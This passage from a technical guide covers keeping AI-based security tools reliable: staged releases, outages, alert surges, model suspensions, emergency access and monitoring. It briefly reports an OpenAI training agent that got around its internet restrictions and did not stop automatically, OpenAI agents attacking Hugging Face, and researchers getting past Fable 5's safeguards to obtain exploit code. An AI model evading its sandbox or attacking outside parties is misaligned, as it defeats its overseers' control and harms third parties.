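The tool relied on a rule that made the filter run a further set of rules. Engineers had used the off switch before, but never on this kind of rule. Cloudflare's older proxy correctly skipped the further rules, but then tried to read their results, which did not exist, and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years. Every site that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard rules went down. These sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and full service returned after about 25 minutes.

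The staged rollout covered the change that looked risky but not the one that looked harmless. An off switch has to act fast in an emergency, so a team should test it in advance on every kind of rule it might have to disable. Outside an emergency, the team can release the same change in stages.

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished Snapstone, a system for releasing configuration changes gradually. It can package anything from a feature file to a single switch. Each team must decide beforehand which measurements show success or failure, how the change will spread and what happens if it fails. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the previous version. Some teams set strict error limits and accept that these will sometimes stop a good release.

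Staged updates can still be frequent. The Cloudflare service that runs customers' own programs started more than 50 releases in one seven-day period. Its least critical groups get updates sooner and more often, starting with free customers.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both of its outages. That is plausible because both faults caused visible errors as soon as they reached a server. But the same health checks could miss a feature file that loads normally but makes the model's verdicts worse.

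### A mail filter that junked messages from Gmail

Microsoft had a failure of that quieter kind in April 2025, when its business email service, Exchange Online, began marking legitimate messages from Gmail as spam. According to the company's notice to customers, quoted in *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, a machine-learning model had misclassified the messages because of "their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". Microsoft fixed the problem by going back to the previous model.

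The notice listed the start as 09:24 UTC on 25 April, although Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's status entries, gives midnight UTC on 26 April. Microsoft confirmed the fix on 1 May, between five and six and a half days after the problem began. Users found the errors hard to interpret. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, Microsoft forum user janakkhadka (2025) described the filter delivering an email to one recipient but quarantining it for another.

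A similar error by a machine-learning model lasted from 22 to 24 April 2025 and mainly affected messages with links to Adobe's sites, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Ordinary rules can fail in the same way. According to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), an updated rule about web addresses quarantined legitimate mail for a week in February 2026.

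A check for crashes or slow answers would not have caught any of these errors. Even the overall share of mail marked as spam might hardly have changed. If 5% of a company's mail comes from Gmail, and the filter starts marking 10% of that mail as spam instead of 2%, the overall share rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A release team should therefore compare verdicts separately for each large sender, file type and group of customers.

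While Microsoft worked on the Gmail problem, it suggested that customers create rules to let Gmail messages through. Such a rule also lets through real phishing sent from Gmail accounts, so it should have an expiry date.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations suffered outages within about a week in November 2026. Officials and commentators soon suggested that AI was partly responsible, because AI tools were finding so many software flaws that organisations were rushing to install fixes. The organisations themselves gave more specific explanations. The table draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, and IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*.

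| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services, for nearly 24 hours | A defect in an update from July |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | Routine maintenance by a contractor replacing copper wiring, according to the transportation secretary |
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers' access to accounts and some transactions | A "technical issue", or a software bug |
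| Apple | iCloud and other customer services | A faulty internal update |
| National Security Agency | Its classified internal network | A "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance |

None of these explanations includes a hurried security fix or a flaw that AI had found. Other people made that link. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner blamed the pressure to fix flaws "immediately, often all at once". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the outages were connected, but added that fixing flaws can briefly disrupt a company's systems. At a House hearing, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called the incidents unrelated, but Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were not coincidences. Administration officials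 said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

The main evidence for the patching theory is the number of fixes. Lichtenberg reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count of over 1,200 flaws addressed by Microsoft that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It also quotes a security executive saying that emergency fixes often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

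These figures show that the pressure is real, but not what caused a particular outage. Lichtenberg notes that the public records don't include whether AI found a flaw, and that the number of flaws needing urgent fixes has not grown much.

Microsoft's outage is the best documented of the five, and it fits the theory poorly. The company said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The update was not rushed either. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a Microsoft executive says it was deployed in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

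Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect could make the servers that direct traffic to Exchange Online stop responding, but only under heavy load. Load tests had missed it because they focused on weaker machines, while the problem was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. On 12 November, some servers were already out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the remaining servers, and North American use was at its peak.

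Each server that failed passed its traffic to the others, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned, and because Microsoft's usual methods could not quickly reverse a change that was months old.

A staged rollout can reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the rollout. The CrowdStrike mismatch went undetected through four releases because none of them triggered it. Release teams should test at peak load, with some servers offline, on every type of hardware in use. They also need a way to undo a change months after they made it.

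The link between AI-found flaws and disruption is clearer in an earlier case. IBTimes UK reports that organisations worldwide rushed on 21 October to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites, after researchers' AI systems helped find them. The US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. AI-found flaws can therefore interrupt services even if every fix works, because systems may be taken offline before they are fixed. Hurried patching may plausibly have contributed to the five November outages, but nobody has publicly shown that it caused any of them.

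### A release procedure

The following procedure applies to code, models, thresholds and data files alike.

1. **Package the parts together.** Give each combination of code, model, threshold and data files a single version number. Restoring an old model with a new threshold creates a combination that nobody has tested.
2. **Check the format.** This is a schema check. It compares the number, names, order and types of the fields with what the running program expects, and it rejects duplicates and oversized files. Then load the package into the real program and run at least one test item that uses each field.
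3. **Replay recent traffic.** Run stored items from the past week through the new version on isolated machines, at full speed. Look for crashes, late answers and rising memory use.
4. **Compare verdicts.** Score the same items with the current version. Have people review the items on which the two versions disagree, or a random sample if there are too many.
5. **Release in stages.** Start with the organisation's own machines, then move to 1%, 10%, 50% and all of the rest. The 1% should be a random sample that includes every major type of hardware and customer.
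6. **Set stop conditions beforehand.** These might include a rise in crashes, late answers or flagged items. Silence from a machine must count as a failure.
7. **Roll back automatically.** Keep the previous package on every machine. If a machine fails to start twice in a row after an update, it should restore that package without needing a network connection.

An analyst comparing two versions' verdicts needs to review only those that differ. Suppose the insurer from earlier replays one day's 200,000 attachments through both versions. The current version holds 68 and the new version holds 95, including 60 that both hold. They disagree on 43 attachments, which one analyst can review in under three hours at four minutes each. If 30 of the 35 newly held attachments are harmless, the insurer should reject the update.

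For an urgent update, a team can shorten each stage to a few minutes. Stages that short would still have exposed the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare faults, which both caused failures almost immediately. They would not expose a moderate rise in false alarms, so where possible, an urgent detection rule should at first raise alerts without blocking anything.

### How long a 1% stage must run

The time needed to notice a rise in false positives depends on how many harmless items pass through the stage. Among *n* harmless items, the number of false alarms averages *n* × *f*₀ at the current false-positive rate, *f*₀, and *n* × *f*₁ at the higher rate the team wants to catch, *f*₁. If errors are independent, the number typically varies by about the square root of its average.

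The team needs a limit that a good update will rarely exceed and a bad one will nearly always exceed. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limit should lie 1.645 standard deviations above the average for a good update and the same number below the average for a bad one:

*n* × *f*₀ + 1.645 × √(*n* × *f*₀) = *n* × *f*₁ − 1.645 × √(*n* × *f*₁).

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2.7 / (√*f*₁ − √*f*₀)².

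The insurer's detector has a false-positive rate of 0.015%. To catch an update that doubles it to 0.03%, the stage needs about 105,000 harmless attachments. The current version would wrongly flag about 16 of these and the bad update about 32, so the team should stop the release if 23 are flagged. At 1% of the insurer's traffic, the stage would receive 2,000 attachments a day, so it would have to run for 53 days. With the same 1% share, a vendor whose customers receive 100 million attachments a day would need two and a half hours.

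| New false-positive rate | Harmless attachments needed | Time at the insurer | Time at the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (doubled) | 105,000 | 53 days | 2.5 hours |
| 0.15% (ten times) | 3,900 | 2 days | 6 minutes |
| 1.5% (a hundred times) | 220 | 3 hours | 20 seconds |

The figures for the larger rises are rough, because they depend on only a few false alarms.

Replaying stored mail suits the insurer better. A week of it contains 1.4 million attachments, on which the current version would raise about 210 false alarms and the bad update about 420. The insurer could see the difference overnight and use its 1% stage mainly to look for crashes and delays.

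The vendor should wait longer than two and a half hours, because it also takes time to learn which flagged messages were harmless. Mail sent at night differs from mail sent during office hours, so the stage should usually last at least a full day. If the filter wrongly holds one newsletter sent to 5,000 people, the vendor should count that as one mistake, because the 5,000 errors are not independent. It should also compare the 1% with customers who still have the old version, since a real phishing campaign would raise the number of flagged messages in both groups.

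Missed attacks are much harder to measure this way. The insurer's 1% stage would receive only about one malicious attachment every two and a half days. If an update cut the detection rate from 95% to 80%, the system would miss one attack every 12 or 13 days at this stage instead of one every 50. The insurer therefore has to test detection before the rollout by running the new version on recent known attacks.

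## Staying available during an attack

Staged releases limit the outages that vendors cause themselves, but attackers also cause outages and can choose when they happen. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Hardly anyone will notice if those minutes fall on quiet nights, but the vendor would also keep its promise if the system failed for the whole of a 43-minute attack and worked for the rest of the month. Buyers therefore need to know the system's availability during attacks. If attacks take up ten hours of the month and all 43 minutes of downtime fall within them, availability during attacks is 92.8%.

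Downtime is likely to cluster during attacks. Attacks set off alerts, which increase the system's load. A flood of traffic that fills the company's internet connection cuts the company off from any detector that runs elsewhere, and the defenders may cut the connection themselves to contain an intruder. An attacker who knows which product protects a network can also attack that product first.

Published availability figures average over customers as well as over time. OpenAI explains in the notes to *Elevated Errors Rate on ChatGPT Agent* (2025) that its availability metrics combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's availability may differ.

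A team can measure availability during attacks by logging when each attack starts and ends, then calculating the share of requests in that period that got a usable answer before the deadline. Serious attacks are rare, so most of the data will have to come from exercises.

### Chains and spare paths

Suppose a triage agent needs the log store, the company's login service and a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which customers reach over the internet. Their availabilities are 99.9%, 99.5% and 99%. The agent works only when all three do, so if they fail independently, its availability is

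0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 98.4%.

The agent is down for about 11.5 hours in a 30-day month, longer than any of its three parts alone. Eliminating log store failures would recover only 43 minutes of that time, while raising the model's availability to 99.9% would recover more than six hours.

A second path helps much more, if it really is separate. Two independent models at 99% are down together 0.01² of the time, which gives 99.99%, or about four minutes a month without either. To allow for common-cause failures, engineers often assume that a share *β* of each path's failures hits both paths. If *u* is the unavailability of one path, the share of time without either is

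*β* × *u* + ((1 − *β*) × *u*)².

With *u* at 1% and *β* at 10%, availability falls to about 99.89%, and the loss grows from four minutes to 47. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a third path with the same weakness would save only three or four minutes. (In a chain, shared failures do the opposite. If the triage agent's three parts always failed at the same moments, it would lose 7.2 hours instead of 11.5, because the outages would overlap.)

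The same arithmetic applies to two security products that share a supplier. Suppose a company buys an email filter from one vendor and laptop monitoring software from another, expecting each to catch what the other misses. Both products call the same hosted model, and the model and each vendor's own software are each up 99.5% of the time. Each product then works about 99% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once for about four minutes a month. But both stop whenever the model does, so the company has neither for 3.6 hours a month. Sharing a cloud region would have the same effect.

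On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration at a networking company kept some people out of OpenAI's websites for just over three hours, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI did not name the company, but the times match Cloudflare's outage that day. A company that filtered bots through Cloudflare and whose analysts used ChatGPT in a browser could have lost both services at once. ChatGPT's mobile apps and the API, the interface through which other programs call OpenAI's models, kept working, so a triage agent that used the API probably would have too. In another incident described by BTW Media, OpenAI's chat, API and coding products could all return errors in the same period, and OpenAI said that the repair involved an infrastructure provider. This doesn't prove that the products shared a physical component, but a customer would be unwise to rely on one as a backup for another.

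Shared code is harder to spot than a shared supplier. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software such as Node.js and Envoy. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could run their own code on affected systems by sending malicious data. Two security products could both contain the flaw even if they came from different vendors and used different clouds and models.

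Buyers should ask each vendor to name its model provider, cloud region, network provider and login service. They can check the answers by blocking each of these in a test and seeing which products stop.

### A surge of alerts

Suppose a triage agent can investigate 300 alerts an hour and 250 normally arrive. An attack raises arrivals to 900 an hour for four hours, so the queue grows by 600 an hour and reaches 2,400. Afterwards the agent has only 50 alerts an hour to spare and needs 48 hours to clear the queue. With capacity *c*, normal arrivals *n* and surge arrivals *s* lasting *h* hours, the clearing time is

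(*s* − *c*) × *h* / (*c* − *n*).

If the agent takes alerts in order of arrival, an alert that arrives at the end of the surge waits eight hours, and one that arrives a day later still waits four. An intruder could therefore set off a surge of alerts first and break in afterwards. A little spare capacity would shorten the backlog considerably. An agent that handled 350 alerts an hour would clear its queue in 22 hours.

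The table compares four ways to cope, with invented figures for how well each works.

| Measure | Queue after four hours | Time to clear | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 48 hours | Any attack that does its damage within eight hours |
| Priority queue | 2,400 | 48 hours | Quiet early signs of an intrusion, which rank low |
| Deduplication, if 80% of the extra alerts are repeats | 320 | 6.4 hours | A real attack grouped with harmless lookalikes |
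| Cheaper first-stage model that closes 60% of alerts during the surge | 240 | 4.8 hours | Attacks that only the better model would recognise |
| Reserved capacity, which raises the limit to 600 an hour during and after the surge | 1,200 | 3.4 hours | Little, unless the surge outgrows it |

A priority queue is useful because it keeps severe alerts from waiting behind trivial ones, but it adds no capacity, so other alerts wait instead. The first sign of an intrusion may be a single odd sign-in, which ranks low, and an attacker can delay its review further by setting off severe alerts elsewhere. The team can reserve a tenth of its capacity for low-ranking alerts picked at random, so that some of them still get reviewed.

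Deduplication groups alerts with the same cause so that the agent investigates them once. It suits scans, which produced nearly all the attack alerts in the ALERT-BENCH test described earlier. However, grouping alerts too broadly can hide an important one. A thousand failed logins and one successful login from the same address may differ only in the result, so the software should start a new group whenever the result, the account or the target machine changes.

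A cheaper first-stage model adds its own mistakes to those of the main agent. If it wrongly closes 5% of real alerts and the main agent wrongly closes 3% of the rest, the two together miss about 8%. The main agent could recheck the 2,160 closures after the surge, but that would take another 43 hours once it had cleared the queue. Letting the first-stage model rank alerts is safer than letting it close them.

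Reserved capacity has the fewest blind spots, and for a hosted model it may cost less than buyers expect. At the AIDA agent's cost of 11 cents an alert, investigating all 2,400 waiting alerts would cost $264. The provider's cap on requests per minute is likely to be a tighter limit than cost. If a new attack hits many of the provider's customers on the same day, they may all ask for more capacity at once, so the buyer should have the extra capacity written into the contract and use it in a drill. Most teams would do well to start with careful deduplication, rank the remaining alerts, and reserve enough capacity for a surge with few duplicates.

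### Inputs that cost too much

An attacker can also use up capacity by making each alert slower to handle, without sending more alerts. A small compressed file may unpack to thousands of times its size. A long, confusing log may lead a triage agent to search repeatedly, and the provider charges for all the text the model processes.

Suppose the agent reaches its 300 alerts an hour by running ten investigations at once, each lasting two minutes. If 5% of alerts take 40 minutes instead, the average rises to 3.9 minutes and capacity falls to 154 an hour. With 250 alerts arriving each hour, about a dozen slow ones are enough to make the queue grow, even without a surge. A limit of six minutes per investigation would cut the average to 2.2 minutes and raise capacity to about 273 an hour.

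The agent must not close an alert just because it has run out of time, or attackers will learn to waste its time. It should pass such alerts to a person, along with whatever it has found. The same rule should apply to limits on file size, the number of searches and spending per case.

A monthly spending cap is more dangerous. If the agent stops when the money runs out, an attacker can disable the defence by running up the bill. When spending reaches the cap, the system should page someone who can raise it and work through its fallbacks in order in the meantime.

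### Who lost access to hosted models in 2025 and 2026

The longest interruption in the table was unrelated to equipment failure. The October 2025 figure comes from IsDown's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025), and the figure for 3 September 2026 comes from Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026). Both sites copy status notices. The other figures are based on statements by OpenAI and Anthropic.

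| Began | Who lost what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | OpenAI's business and education customers lost features such as search and agents | About 21 hours |
| 18 November 2025 | Some visitors could not open OpenAI's websites | About 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 12 June 2026 | All users lost Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Until 1 July for most users, over 18 days |
| 3 September 2026 | Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, met more errors than usual | 1 hour 57 minutes |
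| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI paused research use of its most capable models | 11 days |

The October fault also switched on some features that administrators had turned off. This might have been worse than the missing features for a company that had forbidden staff to connect ChatGPT to its files.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a government order barring foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those it employed. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way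 to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including one of its own older ones, could do the same. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but gave no date for customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

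A service with 99.9% availability would take about 50 years to lose as many hours. Anthropic disputed the order and is not a neutral source on its merits, but whoever was right, a buyer could not have predicted the loss from any record of past outages. Few teams had probably come to depend on the models, which were three days old, but a similar order a year after release would do far more damage.

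Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that companies may also have their own duties under such an order. These can cover internal tools and autonomous agents that route requests to a restricted model, including requests that a company's systems send automatically for foreign staff. A company therefore needs a list of every tool that calls each model, so that it knows which ones to switch off.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 affected different people, though it sounds similar. An agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, which is also what customers pay for, so this wording could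 easily alarm them.

OpenAI later described the pause more narrowly. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that these research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. OpenAI also imposed a pause on its research clusters after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The September pause therefore seems to have stopped OpenAI's researchers without interrupting customers' access, though it may have delayed later models.

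### Refusals, limits and retirements

A hosted model can be running and still refuse requests. Anthropic sets Fable 5's safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This margin against misuse is larger than in any earlier Anthropic release. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as requests to look for vulnerabilities, a task defenders do every day. After the June suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

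When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. That is much better than an empty refusal, like the ones GPT-5 returned in the triage benchmark described earlier. But a model that the team never tested for the job may then do part of an investigation. The team should log which model answered each request and test the agent with both models.

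Refusals are probably most common on real attacks, because those cases are the most likely to contain exploit code. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real, and the provider refuses 30% of the real ones and 0.4% of the rest. It refuses only about ten alerts in total, so the model is available for 99% of all alerts but only 70% of real attacks. Buyers should measure refusals separately on attack cases.

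Usage limits can also restrict defenders during an attack. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that, they had to buy credits. In a short emergency, per-minute limits matter more than weekly ones. The four-hour surge above would add only about 6% to a week's alerts but would more than triple the hourly rate.

Providers also retire old models. With good notice, the team can plan for this, but it must repeat its tests on the replacement before the old model is withdrawn. The contract should therefore set a notice period longer than those tests take.

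### Running a model locally

When a company runs a model on its own machines, no provider can suspend the model, retire it or place a new classifier in front of it. The model also keeps working when the defenders cut the internet connection. It may still refuse some requests because of its training.

The question hardly arises for many detectors, because their models are small enough to run on a laptop, as CrowdStrike's do. It matters for triage agents, where the evidence on capability is mixed. The AIDA tests showed that results with open-weight models depend heavily on which model a team picks. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the task was easy, and success on one routine task is weak evidence that a model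 can handle a complicated intrusion. A team therefore has to compare the models on its own cases.

A local model can use only the hardware the company already has, so a surge in demand may overwhelm it sooner than it would a large provider. The company must also maintain the machines and protect them from an intruder who is already on its network. If the model needs the company's login service or a daily licence check over the internet, it may stop working in the same emergencies as a hosted model.

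Security teams can reasonably use a hosted model for difficult investigations and keep a local one in regular use as a standby. Suppose the hosted model wrongly closes 3% of real alerts, the local one wrongly closes 10%, and ten real alerts arrive each day. If the hosted model were suspended for 18 days, the team would miss about 13 more alerts by using the local one. Without a standby, analysts would have to read 6,000 alerts a day.

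### Getting in when the login is down

A circular dependency exists when two systems each need the other to start or to recover. For example, a company's login service might send every sign-in to a detector for scoring and refuse any sign-in the detector can't score. If the detector crashes, the engineers who could repair it can't sign in.

Cloudflare protects its own infrastructure with its own security products. Cloudflare (2026) reports that in both of its 2025 outages, security systems blocked staff from tools they needed for the repair, and other internal systems were down as well. Its emergency "break glass" procedures let people raise their own access rights for urgent work, but only a handful of people could use them, and only for a limited set of tools.

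The company then reviewed the tools that engineers need to see what is happening, find the fault and change live systems. It built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, as well as emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill. Automated checks keep the backup paths working between drills. Cloudflare doesn't say how quickly people gained access, so other companies can copy the method but have no target time.

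A smaller company can find its own dependency loops on paper. It lists the tools needed to restore the AI security system, writes down what each one depends on, and follows each chain until it reaches something that depends on nothing else or returns to a tool already on the list. The list should include the chat program the team uses to plan its response and the document that explains the emergency procedure.

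An intruder could also use an emergency path to get around the normal controls. Opening it to more people makes it more useful but also more dangerous. The company can require two people to approve each use, make the access expire within hours, and send an alarm that an intruder can't silence. It should change any shared passwords after every drill.

The controls behind the path also need testing. In OpenAI's September incident, the training run did not stop automatically as expected, according to Business Standard. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The delay was partly due to confusion over whether they should stop it.

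### A crisis exercise

The exercise below is for the team whose agent handles 300 alerts an hour. It combines several faults because an attack may well do the same. The organisers should run it on a copy of the system or mark the staged alerts for later removal. One person should have the authority to stop the exercise if a real attack begins. The time limits are examples.

| Hour | What the organisers do | The team passes if |
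|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raise alerts from 250 to 900 an hour and hide 20 staged attack alerts among them | The agent closes none of the 20, and the severe ones reach a person within 15 minutes |
| 1 | Add a dozen inputs that would each take 40 minutes | Every one reaches its time limit and goes to a person, and the agent still handles at least 250 alerts an hour |
| 2 | Block the hosted model and announce that nobody knows when it will return | The local model takes over within five minutes, and the team can name every other product that has stopped |
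| 3 | Disable the company's login service | Two engineers who did not plan the exercise reach the manual stop by the emergency path within ten minutes, and their entry sets off an alarm |
| 4 | End the surge and restore everything | The team returns to the hosted model gradually, rechecks what the local model closed, and clears the queue within 24 hours |

A team that has prepared nothing will fail the last row, because its queue would take 48 hours to clear even if the model never went down. Somebody should also send an update every 30 minutes to the departments that depend on the system. Cloudflare now updates its customers at fixed intervals during incidents, even when it has nothing new to report.

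A system that catches all 20 staged attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, so the exercise is a better test of the arrangements than of the detection rate. The organisers should send the most experienced engineer home for the day, because if the others can't find the manual stop without her, she is another single point of failure.

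## Watching the system in use and handing cases to people

An exercise tests a team for a few hours with attacks that the organisers know about. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which alerts are real, and the team finds out late or never. If a triage agent closes an alert in March and ransomware appears on the same server in June, the team learns of the mistake three months later. If the intruder only copies some files and leaves, the team may never learn of the mistake.

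The records look good because they contain only the mistakes that someone checked for. The triage agent in the earlier staffing example closed 952 alerts a day, including two real ones. A team that reviewed only the escalated alerts would record no wrong closures.

### Four sources of evidence

| Evidence | Arrives within | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the scores | Hours | A change in the inputs, or in how the model scores them | Whether the verdicts got worse |
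| Random audits of closed cases | Days | Wrong closures of any kind, if they are common enough | Rare mistakes, and attacks that raised no alert |
| Planted test attacks | Minutes | Whether the system still catches known attacks | How it does on new ones |
| Incidents found by other means | Weeks or months | Real misses, including new attacks | Intrusions that nobody found |

Score monitoring needs no labels. A common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of items below each score in two samples and finds the largest gap. If 2% of files scored above 0.5 last month and 5% do this week, the largest gap is at least 3 percentage points. With 10,000 files in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above 1.9 points only about 5% of the time, so this one is probably real. With 200,000 files in each, a gap of 0.43 points would meet the same 5% threshold, and a busy system would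 raise alarms over trivial changes. The team should also set a minimum gap for raising an alarm.

A real shift may still be harmless. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) looked at 250 alarms from such a monitor on network traffic and measured how much a retrained model would have helped after each one. The size of the shift had almost no correlation with the benefit (between −0.01 and +0.05). The current model's recent accuracy predicted the benefit far better (−0.67 to −0.70), but measuring accuracy requires labels. Missing a harmful shift is worse than raising an alarm over a harmless one. If 100 of a million daily events are attacks and a new tool makes all 100 look harmless, the distribution of scores moves by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for any monitor to detect.

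Random audits work better for triage agents than for detectors. If analysts recheck 50 of the agent's 952 daily closures, at five minutes each, they spend a little over four hours a day and find a wrong closure about every nine or ten days. Even if a week of 350 audits found no errors, the wrong-closure rate could still be almost 0.9%, or eight real alerts a day. The detector behind that agent passes almost a million events a day, one of them malicious, so random audits of those events would almost never find it. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues estimate that the number of random inspections needed to find one attack is about one divided by the base rate. In their simulation, inspecting flows that had raised alerts cut the search by a factor of five to eight. But that sample favours attacks that the system already flags, so the team still needs a random sample for measurement.

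Auditors should not see the agent's verdict until they have reached their own. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI companion in a working security operations centre, the researchers decided they could not treat the analysts as independent judges of the companion's accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them. The paper suggests hiring outside analysts to redo some of the tickets.

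Of the four sources, only incidents that surface some other way, such as through a customer's complaint or an alarm from another product, regularly include attacks nobody had thought of. The team should check how the system handled each one. If the agent escalated 15 of 20 such incidents, its estimated escalation rate would be 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The true rate is probably below 75%, since attacks that evade one product often evade others too.

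### A rule for planted attacks

A planted attack is a safe imitation with a known answer, such as a disarmed malicious file or a staged sign-in to an account that the team created for the purpose. Say the team plants 50 a week and expects the system to detect 95%. It will miss 2.5 on average, and the number will vary by chance. If the tests are independent and the miss rate is *m*, the chance of seven or more misses is

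P(7 or more) = Σ C(50, *k*) × *m*ᵏ × (1 − *m*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 7 to 50,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of 50.

| True detection rate | Average misses a week | Weeks with seven or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 90% | 5 | 23% |
| 85% | 7.5 | 64% |
| 80% | 10 | 90% |

An alarm set at seven misses a week will go off by mistake about once in 85 weeks, and it will catch a fall to 80% in the first week nine times out of ten. It is slow to detect a fall to 90%, so the team can also add up the misses over four weeks and act if they reach 18 in 200 tests. A healthy system reaches 18 about 1% of the time, and a system at 90% does so about 70% of the time.

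These figures depend on the tests being different from one another, and they describe only the attacks on the list. Testers can imitate only attacks they know about, and the vendor probably knew about them too and trained the model on them. If the system detects 95% of attacks of the listed kinds and none of a new kind that makes up 30% of real attacks, its real detection rate is 66.5%, but the planted tests will still show 95%.

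Planted tests are much better at catching breakage, such as a log source that stopped sending data, a changed threshold or an update that weakened the model. The team should vary the tests, withhold the list of tests from the vendor and remove the tests from any training data.

### Detecting and explaining a shift

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) presents a system that detects a shift, selects examples of it and updates itself, all without new labels from people.

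1. **Learn what normal looks like.** They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each traffic record and then rebuilds it, on labelled traffic. Training places normal records close together and pushes attacks away. Each record then gets a score for its similarity to the average normal record.
2. **Label new traffic.** The system fits one bell curve to the scores of normal records and another to those of attacks. A new record gets the label whose curve fits its score better. The compressing and rebuilding halves of the network each produce a pair of curves, and the system uses whichever pair lies further apart.
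3. **Detect the shift.** It turns the scores into probabilities of being normal and compares old and new traffic. To see whether chance could explain the difference, it shuffles the old and new records together many times and measures the difference after each shuffle.
4. **Explain the shift.** It searches for the smallest set of old and new records that reproduces the new distribution.
5. **Adapt.** It trains a copy of the model on that set, using the labels from step 2. A penalty discourages the copy from changing which records it treats as similar, so that it doesn't forget the old traffic.

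The explanation is a short list of records, and an analyst must still work out what caused the change. The list is still useful. If most of the records come from one new backup server, for example, the analyst can find the cause in minutes.

The researchers trained a model on traffic recorded at Kyoto University in 2007, adapted it to traffic from 2011 and tested it on traffic from 2011 to 2014. They also adapted a model from the 2017 Canadian collection to one from 2019. They report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than those of one earlier method and up to 7.42% higher than those of another.

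The 2019 result deserves little weight. Almost all of that dataset is attack traffic, so the researchers balanced it by generating artificial normal traffic, which makes up 98% of the normal records. They appear to have done this before splitting the data, which would put near-copies of the same records in both the training and test sets. They also kept internet addresses and timestamps as inputs, which a model can use to recognise the laboratory's machines. The Kyoto test is better evidence because it covers several years of real traffic.

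### How a system learns its own mistakes

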